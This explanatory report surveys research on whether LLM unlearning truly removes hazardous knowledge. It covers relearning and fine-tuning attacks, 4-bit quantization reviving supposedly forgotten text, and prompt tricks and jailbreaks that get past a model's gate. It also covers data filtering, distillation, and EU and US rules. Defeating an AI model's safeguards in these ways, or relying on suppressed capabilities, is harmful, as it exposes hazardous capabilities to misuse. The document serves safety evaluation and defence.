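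In the main experiments, they used Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta. They removed the dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions that they had filtered to reduce overlap. They tried RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers. The attacker had 628 questions for retraining, and the test used another 157. They measured

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining).

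For every method, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy, provided that unlearning had reduced its accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% and the treated one 62%, the treated model would have recovered 89% of the original accuracy but only 82% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge. The historical dates were still recoverable even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

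The exception was the invented birthdays, which the researchers had to teach the model by fine-tuning before removing them. For these, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse. If so, tests that use freshly taught facts may make unlearning look better than it is. In TOFU, one of the most popular of these tests, researchers teach a model about fictitious authors and then try to make it forget them.

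Deeb and Roger define full removal more strictly than either of the definitions of erasure by history and by cost. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Full removal requires

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights should look no different. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not need this much and that it may be enough to make information very hard to reach. But 628 questions are a tiny amount of training, so the models they tested fail a standard based on effort as well.

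### Loosely related text can be enough

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that an attacker who has none of the removed material can still revive it with public text on related subjects. They applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, using the biology and cybersecurity texts that accompany WMDP, then fine-tuned the models on general background paragraphs that contained no direct answers to the test questions.

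The models answered 70 WMDP questions in their own words, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. In one case, gradient ascent had cut the average grade to 1.27, and the extra training raised it to 6.2. In a separate experiment on Zephyr, the untreated model averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered the average to between 1 and 1.67, and retraining raised it back to between 5.08 and 5.2.

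This design is weaker than Deeb and Roger's at ruling out reteaching, because the background paragraphs cover the same subjects as the questions. Hu and colleagues ran a cleaner test with the Harry Potter books. They trained Llama-2-7B on the books, applied unlearning, and then retrained it on excerpts after removing every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". After light unlearning, the retrained model produced her name in more than 70% of the tests. Heavier unlearning made the name harder to recover.

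Hu and colleagues think this happens because most unlearning methods make each word of the unwanted text less likely but leave the associations between words in place. They tested the idea on a model that had memorised lists of first names, some of which contained the pair "Anthony Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". If the pair had originally appeared seven times, the retrained model completed it in every test. If it had appeared three times, the model completed it in 23% of tests, and if it had appeared once, the model never did. Strongly associated knowledge therefore seems to be the easiest to recover.

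Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but could not get it to complete sentences on the unlearned material.

### Compression can undo unlearning by accident

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, often so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that it can bring back unlearned text without any retraining. Models treated with unlearning methods that try to preserve other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After compression to 4 bits, they kept 83%. Compression to 8 bits made little difference.

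Zhang and colleagues removed news articles and the Harry Potter novels, not hazardous knowledge. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely some of their models matched the original text when continuing passages from the novels. NPO is an unlearning method that trains the model to treat the unwanted text as a bad answer.

| Model | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
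| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a constraint | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a constraint | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Before compression, the model treated with gradient ascent looked just like one that had never trained on the novels. After compression to 4 bits, the treated model scored 75.6 and the other scored 13.6. Compression cannot add the text of a novel to a model, so the treated model must still have contained it after gradient ascent.

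The explanation is rounding. Compression to N bits moves every weight to the nearest multiple of a step

Δ = (largest weight) / 2ᴺ⁻¹.

Coarse enough rounding turns an unlearned model back into something close to the original, because unlearning methods deliberately make small changes to the weights to avoid damaging the rest of the model. If the largest weight is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. When unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 6, both values round to 0 at 4 bits and the change disappears, but at 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 6.3 and the change survives.

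Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to a few selected parts of the network. With one method, this cut the score after 4-bit compression from 17.9 to 0, but the model's score on a truthfulness test also fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined the same problem on WMDP. With the existing methods they tested, the typical change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the rounding step. Their method, MANSU, first looks for the circuit behind the hazardous answers, the connected parts of the network that contribute most to them. It changes only weights in that circuit, then enlarges any change that rounding would wipe out.

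The enlargement is necessary because concentrating the change in fewer weights is not enough. If an unlearning method can make only a certain total change before it harms the model, confining that change to a fraction f of the weights makes each weight's change about 1/√f times larger. MANSU alters about 3.2% of the weights, which makes each change less than 6 times larger, but the shortfall is a factor of at least 47.

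On Llama-3.1-8B, MANSU reduced the biology score from 76.3% to 43.0%, and 4-bit compression lowered it further to 39.0%. The MMLU score fell only from 60.3% to 57.3%. Withstanding compression is a gain in durability, but 39% is well above the 25% expected from guessing. The main experiments tested only compression, not retraining.

Their results for older methods suggest that compression threatens hazard unlearning less than the Harry Potter figures imply, but many of the treated models had little to recover because unlearning had either barely changed them or ruined them. Gradient ascent on the same model left a biology score of 26.0%, which rose to 31.0% after compression. Before compression, the gradient-ascent model scored 23.5% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing. The largest rise in their main results was 13.3 points, for cybersecurity on Qwen-3-8B.

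### Inhibition instead of erasure

Rounding does not explain why retraining works so well. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside unlearned models for the reason. They estimated how much each neuron, a single number in the model's internal activity, pushes the model towards the answer it should forget:

influence = (the neuron's activity) × (the change in the answer's probability per unit of that activity).

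Yang and colleagues found that after unlearning, the neurons that carry a fact kept most of their positive influence on the model's ability to produce it. Erasure should have removed that influence. Instead, negative influence grew much more than positive influence fell, because the model had acquired what they call spurious unlearning neurons, which suppress the fact. Further training can disrupt these neurons, and the model then produces the fact again.

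They found another sign of this in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. At each layer, they checked whether the internal activity favoured the right answer or a wrong one. In some later layers it favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. To fall that far below chance, the model must still hold some information about the right answer.

Their method, SSIUU, penalises any growth in negative influence during unlearning. They removed facts about celebrities from the Llama model and from a Qwen model of the same size, then retrained the models on 10% or 30% of the removed facts. They tested the models on other facts from the removed set, starting with questions that each model got wrong. On Llama, the larger retraining set raised accuracy to 73.3% after gradient ascent and 75.5% after RMU, but only to 14.3% after SSIUU.

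The low score of 14.3% may just mean that the model kept giving the same wrong answers. Each question had three options, so a model that began to guess afresh would get about a third of the questions right. Yang and colleagues also tested retraining on 1,000 unrelated examples. This gave little clear evidence of recovery on Llama, where no method scored above 33.3%, about what guessing would achieve. On Qwen, however, it raised the gradient-ascent model's score to 63.6%, so even fine-tuning on unrelated data can sometimes undo unlearning.

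### Dormant circuits and spare copies

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suggest a related reason. Ordinary unlearning may switch off a harmful circuit while leaving its weights intact. The training algorithm chooses which weights to change by tracing their effect on the output, so it cannot find a circuit that is switched off. Unlearning then stalls, leaving the circuit in place for an attacker to switch back on.

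MUDMAN deals with this by simulating the attacker. During unlearning, it trains a copy of the model on the unwanted material, which should reactivate the dormant circuits. It calculates the unlearning changes on the copy and applies them to the real model. It also discards any weight change that would worsen the model's performance on ordinary text.

Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method that also simulates an attacker, by 40%. They tried to remove knowledge of Python programming or molecular biology from models with 14 million, 135 million and about one billion weights, and tested every method against the same amount of retraining. Their only attack was fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that Deeb and Roger's test would be needed to show whether MUDMAN removes a capability or only makes it harder to recover.

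Knowledge may also survive because a model stores it redundantly. Sondej and colleagues cite experiments by Lo and others in which models quickly relearned a deleted concept by using neurons with similar meanings. Redundancy would be a problem even for a method that completely destroys the main circuit. There is less direct evidence for redundancy than for small weight changes or inhibition, but redundancy fits the general finding that training spreads a fact across many weights.

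### The directions that retraining restores first

A model's internal activity on a body of text varies mostly along a few directions, its dominant components, which many passages share. The many remaining directions, or minor components, each account for little of the variation. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning mainly shifts activity along the dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of this shift.

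Their simplified theory of training predicts the share of a shift that an attacker reverses:

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variation along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose that an attacker trains long enough to reverse 90% of the shift along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variation, the same training reverses only about 2%. Xiao and colleagues therefore ignore the dominant components when they calculate what unlearning should change, so that its effect falls mainly on the minor ones.

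They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B using Deeb and Roger's design, giving the attacker 80% of the questions. The table shows accuracy on the rest. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that disrupts the output of certain layers, and CIR is an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the weight changes.

| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
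|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The untreated model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology, so retraining restored nearly all of the RMU model's cybersecurity performance. The full combination kept the attacked model's biology score close to chance and lowered its MMLU score by less than a point. This is the best result among these newer methods on a test that rules out reteaching. Much of the improvement is due to CIR, since targeting minor components made little difference when Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU alone. They did not test whether their models withstand compression or cleverly worded prompts.

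Unlearning can appear to succeed when it has not. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes modest retraining of 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points on hazardous questions, and a version made with a variant of RMU regained 30. MaxEnt had failed similarly in the GRAM experiments. Some versions hardly recovered, but their general behaviour had already collapsed, which would lower their scores whether or not the hazardous knowledge had been erased.

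### More refusals with the same knowledge

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported how much a model's behaviour can change while its knowledge remains in place. His method records the model's internal activity on harmless questions close to the hazardous subject. It then runs gradient ascent on hazardous text, but allows only weight changes that barely affect the recorded activity.

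The share of hazardous requests that Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, complied with fell from 17.9% to 1.5%. The model still answered every harmless question in the matched set. But its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, or about 26 fewer correct answers out of 1,987.

Ronchetti had not trained the model to refuse anything. He suggests that it already tended to refuse hazardous requests, and that making technical answers less likely made it refuse more. SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused before the same treatment, did not start refusing afterwards. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusal and does not erase the facts. When the hazardous score did fall a long way, general ability fell too. On Granite-4.2-3B, one setting cut the cybersecurity score from 38.4% to 28.1%, but it also cut the MMLU score from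 52.4% to 32.3%.

The Qwen model also passed a retraining test. Ronchetti fine-tuned it for 100 steps on hazardous passages and saw no rise in its cybersecurity score. However, the model had lost so little that there was almost nothing to regain. Resistance to relearning is evidence of erasure only if the model has first lost the knowledge.

### Small models, short attacks and facts instead of skills

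A failed attack on an unlearned model proves much less than a successful one. Deeb and Roger needed only a few hundred questions to restore most of what Llama had supposedly lost. The newer methods have withstood attacks of roughly that size, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with attacks of up to 10,000 steps. Steps in different experiments are not equivalent, but nobody has shown that the newer methods make relearning as hard as it is for a filtered control.

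The choice of retraining data matters as much as the length of the attack. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares three kinds of retraining on TOFU. A model could look robust when the attacker retrained it only on material it was supposed to remember, yet return most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had some of the forgotten material. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored very well on TOFU before any attack, but it also did worse after the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten set for a single pass.

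All these models are small, with between 14 million and about nine billion weights, and it is unclear whether larger ones would be easier or harder to treat. Sadhu and colleagues' analysis gives one reason to expect compression to undo the treatment more easily in larger models. If a method alters the same fraction of the weights, the change it can safely make to each one shrinks with the square root of the model's size. A model 100 times larger would allow changes only a tenth as big, while the rounding step used in compression might stay about the same. They have not checked this above eight billion weights.

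Most of the tests also ask about facts, usually with multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger's method requires pieces of knowledge that are independent of one another, so it cannot easily test a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with others. Recovering hidden facts therefore does not prove that the full capability has returned. But hiding facts may not remove the capability either. *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned general mathematics from a set of exercises. If a developer suppresses its answers to those exercises, the model can still solve new ones, whereas a model retrained without the exercises would lack the skill.

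### Attackers without the weights

Most of these attacks require access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, which many users of commercial models lack. Hu and colleagues accept this limit, and add that prompt filters might still stop someone who has restored a model's knowledge through a fine-tuning service. Unlearning may be a useful safeguard for a model that people can reach only by sending text, even if the knowledge is still there.

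Prompts alone, without access to the model's weights, can sometimes weaken the suppression. When Ronchetti put one harmless question and answer before each hazardous request, his treated model's compliance rose from 1.5% to 15.8%, still well below the untreated model's 37.4%. Yoon and colleagues note that rewording a question or asking it in another language can also bring out content that a model has supposedly forgotten.

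Once a developer publishes the weights, the reply no longer applies. Even someone who compresses the model just to fit it on a laptop may partly undo the unlearning. Yoon and colleagues ask researchers who control a model's outputs to say so and not to claim deletion. A developer can reasonably follow the same rule and describe the knowledge in its unlearned model as suppressed, unless it has shown that relearning takes about as much training as it does in a control model trained on filtered data.

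## Does never teaching the capability amount to true erasure?

A model trained on filtered data automatically passes the relative test for erasure, because it is the baseline for that test. It may still fail the other part of the standard, the minimum value for C(M), because the filter may have let some hazardous text through.

### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues reduced the computing their filter needed by checking most documents only for keywords. A language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, which Li and colleagues had collected alongside WMDP, and a program searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. The stronger version of the filter discarded all the others. In the weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the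 last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless, which cut the discarded share of that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. That left 868. In a second test, they had each model rate every possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and they lost no measurable ability outside biology.

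The attack consisted of fine-tuning each model on the hazardous documents in two passes, about 305 million tokens in total. Filtering held up better than circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. A company that downloads a filtered model and adapts it to a harmless purpose is therefore unlikely to give it the hazardous capability by accident.

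### What it costs to run 10,000 steps

When the University of Oxford announced the study, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. The attack used only 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining and took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost roughly $100 if each rented for $3 an hour. At that price, anyone who can run the first hundred steps can run thousands more.

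They expect the data to be the larger expense, perhaps tens of thousands of dollars plus considerable expert help, based on the $200,000 that Li and colleagues spent on WMDP. But that sum also paid for expert-written test questions, which an attacker does not need, and much of the text is published science. The harder part is probably knowing which papers matter. Real weapons knowledge may be much harder to assemble than WMDP's harmless stand-in, though O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the attack's success.

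### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also studied document filtering in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite both studies as evidence that filtering whole documents can suppress knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But they object that documents are too coarse a unit. If a long news article has one useful sentence about a disease, the filter must either keep the sentence or throw out the article. Even small scraps of text can matter, since GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up basic French from the occasional quotation.

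Rathi and Radford label individual tokens instead. In the milder version, the labelled tokens remain in the text as context, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the stronger version, a placeholder replaces them. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities.

They measure the effect as a slowdown:

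slowdown = (computing used to train the filtered model) / (computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well).

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with the placeholder method. A model filtered with the placeholder method was therefore about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. The slowdown grew with model size. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance, and one generated the false explanation that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

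These models were also easier to control in one respect. After the same refusal training, models trained with the placeholder refused new medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that their token-gated model refused more precisely when it knew more, but the two tasks differ. Rathi and Radford think their models only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, and the same models were worse than an unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model may be able to refuse a whole subject without knowing much about it, but may need that knowledge to distinguish between topics within the subject.

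The figure of 7,000 describes a model before anyone attacks it, and an attacker does not have to make up the missing computing by training from scratch. At 1.8 billion weights, the placeholder models needed about 13 times as much medical text as an RMU model to match the unfiltered model, while the document-filtered models needed 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. With every method, larger models could recover with a smaller share of their original training.

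### Training against the subject from the start

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first remove the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all training tokens, and train normally on the rest. After every 50 steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of what they removed. In effect, they apply unlearning throughout pretraining to knowledge that the filter has mostly kept out.

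They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on everything. The table shows how many million tokens this took for their smallest and largest models. They applied RMU to the document-filtered model after pretraining.

| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights | Ratio to document filtering, larger model |
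|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1.47 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 | 2.16 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

The largest DETER model predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered one, though it did worse on biology questions. DETER became much harder to undo as the models grew, whereas document filtering did not. Claims that filtering improves with scale therefore need to specify whether they mean the model's abilities at release or the amount of text an attacker needs to undo the filtering.

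It is unclear why the method works. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related idea, mixing false biology into the training data, and it often raised their filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that gradient ascent avoids this problem because it makes the medical predictions less likely without training the model to make specific other ones, while ordinary training keeps reinforcing everything else. They have not established whether their models contain less medical knowledge or only organise it in a way that slows relearning. If the knowledge is still there, someone might find a faster attack.

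One of their experiments shows how misleading a test before the attack can be. A training algorithm keeps running averages of past weight changes to guide the next one, and DETER keeps separate averages for ordinary training and gradient ascent. When Glarou and Jaggi used shared averages for both in the smallest model, its error on medical text rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. The capability looked far more thoroughly suppressed, but restoring it took slightly less text.

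### Can suppression be better than never having learned?

Erasure usually ranks above suppression because suppressed knowledge comes back quickly. Undoing DETER took 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone, which seems to reverse that order, but DETER includes filtering as well as suppression. In the smallest models, suppression without filtering also made relearning harder, but it damaged general ability more for the same resistance. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model trained on unfiltered data might have enough capacity to learn medicine despite the suppression. RMU, which they applied after training, increased the text an attacker needed by less than half. The DETER result therefore doesn't help a developer who wants to hide a capability that a finished model already has.

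If C(M)/C(F) can reach 20, the cost definition has to treat a ratio of 1 as the minimum a standard accepts, not the most it can require. The ratio also depends on the choice of control. DETER's ratio falls from 20 to about 9 when the control is token filtering, so a developer could improve its result by choosing a weaker filter for comparison.

The absolute numbers are much less impressive. About 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the pretraining data, undid DETER. That is perhaps fifteen or twenty books. Plain filtering failed after about one book, while O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 305 million tokens, probably because the two studies measured different things. Predicting a medical paper depends a lot on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, while WMDP's questions require particular facts. On medical exam questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models scored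 lower than plain filtered ones until the end of the attack, but token filtering was just as effective by then.

### Copying only what a model shows

Distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another, may give a developer with a finished model much of the benefit of filtering. Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They applied unlearning to a trained model, the teacher, and then trained a new model, the student, from random weights to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities.

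Unlearning often leaves knowledge in the teacher model's weights, but the student model is trained only on the teacher's outputs. If the teacher has a dormant circuit that never affects those outputs, nothing in the training would lead the student to develop one. Rathi and Radford report that a student made this way can match a model trained only on harmless data.

The teacher's hazardous capability still has to be well suppressed, because any hazardous detail in its outputs becomes training material for the student. A teacher that reliably avoids the right answer also reveals which answer is right. The evidence is also limited so far. O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments used at most 500 million weights and 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning, a twentieth of the steps in their own attack. The developer also has to train a new model, an expense that unlearning was meant to avoid.

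### Hazardous text that the filter misses

Every filter makes mistakes. Rathi and Radford tested how much these mistakes matter by deliberately corrupting their labels. When the labels were initially good, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens.

A developer can compensate by discarding any training data that looks even slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that this worked for models large enough to relearn the lost harmless material from what remained, though it lowered performance generally. They also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that remain in the data. Their largest model was far too small to test this.

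Missed text is also a problem for DETER, because suppression acts only on documents that the classifier found. It counters the missed ones only if its effect spreads to them. Glarou and Jaggi also used the classifier to choose some of their test documents, and they admit that the tests may miss the same kinds of text. Gradient routing, the approach behind SGTM and GRAM, handles missing labels better.

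### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Even a perfect filter cannot control what people later put in the model's prompt. *UnUnlearning*, a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, describes this problem. In O'Brien and colleagues' summary, a model does not need to contain harmful information to provide it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, as the unfiltered model did.

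Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with a search tool good enough to find the text could read it without the model. That reply is fair when the user wants a single fact, but weaker when a beginner needs help combining thirty papers or working out why an experiment failed.

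For a model that stays on the developer's servers, this weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted user logs in. This is a gate, but the hazardous knowledge is outside the weights, so someone who steals them gets only the filtered model. The developer can also lock the database, log access to it or delete it by ordinary means.

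### Claude Opus 5 and skills that nobody taught

Filters can remove only what someone recognises as hazardous, and some hazardous capabilities may develop from harmless material. A recent case is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with the previous version, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still came close to Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger model for cybersecurity, at finding software vulnerabilities, but it was much worse at exploiting them to build working attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, cautions against conflating these two skills.

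Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives results with the safeguards turned off. In OSS-Fuzz, the model looks for unknown flaws in open-source programs and tries to exploit them. In the Firefox test, it starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser running without some of its usual defences. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and CyScenarioBench simulates attacks with many stages.

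| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more informative because Anthropic avoided cyber training for both Opus models. The share of programs in which the model found a flaw doubled between the two, and working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131 out of 250. Anthropic attributes the improvement to greater general capability. Mythos 5's lead suggests that leaving out specialised training may limit a model's performance at the harder stage, although the models may differ in other ways.

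The lead also depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Opus 5 on attacks against simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. That version completed one of the attacks from start to finish in eight out of ten attempts. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's own tests, but by September the next version, Opus 5.5, equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every one, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. If Anthropic again avoided cyber training, general progress was enough to close the gap in exploitation.

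None of this tests filtering. Avoiding cyber tasks in training is much weaker than removing every document about security, and Opus 5 was probably trained on many of them. But it is hard to say what a thorough filter would remove. Finding a flaw largely means reading code carefully, and a model that could not do that would be a worse programmer. According to The Decoder, the UK institute regards advanced cyber skills as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

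### How much protection the best methods buy

How fully filtering erases a capability depends on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but they found that it did not reliably suppress broad tendencies such as toxicity. Virology fits the first description fairly well. Cyber skills, though not a tendency, also draw on a lot of ordinary material, so filtering may achieve little there unless the developer is willing to give up a model that programs well.

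Where filtering works, it stops the easiest attacks. Compression, harmless fine-tuning or a few hundred examples no longer restore the capability, because the model has little of it to recover. The attacker instead needs a body of relevant text and enough expertise to choose it. That would probably stop most curious amateurs, but a well-funded group could obtain both. Training against the subject may further increase the amount of text needed, though so far only from about one book to twenty in small models.

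A developer can report how much retraining the model withstood, on what material, and how it scored on the capability by the end, rather than declare the capability gone. Even strong resistance to retraining protects the public only if attackers have no easier option. Someone who can download an unfiltered model of similar strength has no reason to spend a day retraining the filtered one.

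## What have governments and laboratories accepted so far?

The main rules for advanced AI require a developer to reduce the risk from a hazardous capability to an acceptable level, but not to remove the capability. Filtered training data, refusals, classifiers and restricted access can all count towards that. How much evidence a developer needs before it can rely on a gate is less settled. The question became urgent in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to take a public model offline after researchers found a way past its gate.

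### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to fulfil those duties, and companies that don't sign it can show compliance by other means. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Their statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

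Measure 5.1 of the Code calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). The Code gives eight unranked examples of safeguards, including filtering the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The measure does not favour a model that lacks a capability over one that keeps it behind a gate.

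How robust the safeguards must be depends partly on how the developer releases the model. On a closed service, a gate mainly has to withstand clever prompts. If the developer publishes the weights, the safeguards also have to withstand fine-tuning. For an open-weight model that would otherwise be dangerous, the Code may therefore require something close to erasure, though it doesn't use that word.

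The Code also makes it hard to conceal a gated capability from the regulator. The developer must send the EU's AI Office a report comparing two assessments of the model's risks, one with safeguards in place and one with its capabilities fully elicited. The two should differ a lot for a gated model and very little for one whose capability is gone. The developer must also state when its safety argument would no longer hold, and allow a margin in case someone circumvents or switches off the safeguards. In most cases it must give some outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so the drafters evidently expected many developers to keep an unrestricted copy.

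A separate commitment requires the developer to protect the weights from theft by outsiders and insiders until it publishes or securely deletes them. The developer is exempt if anyone can download a more capable model. This is sensible, since a thief has little reason to steal a model worse than one they can download. But a model that is weaker overall may still be better at virology, so the exemption is safe only if the regulator compares the two models on each hazardous capability.

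The Code's remedies for an unacceptable risk include withdrawing or recalling the model, but neither works on copies people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, makes the same point. It also finds that safety practices differ widely between developers and countries, and that there are no commonly adopted standards.

### American guidance and state laws

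NIST's January 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models is voluntary and flexible. It suggests safeguards such as filtering training data, training models to refuse, and restricting access. It also warns that developers have few ways to limit a model's spread or modification once its weights are widely available.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act work mainly through disclosure. When both were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that they would require large developers to publish how they assess and mitigate risk and how they secure their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish such safety frameworks. A developer can satisfy such a law with a gate if it describes the gate honestly and does what it has promised. SB 53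 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so calling a gated capability "removed" might put a developer at greater legal risk than using the gate.

The state laws give regulators little warning that a gate is failing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares these laws with a federal draft from June 2026, notes that the state definitions of a "critical safety incident" require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A jailbreak that exposed an entire hazardous capability but had not yet caused harm would probably not qualify.

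### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

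- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet standards that the government sets.

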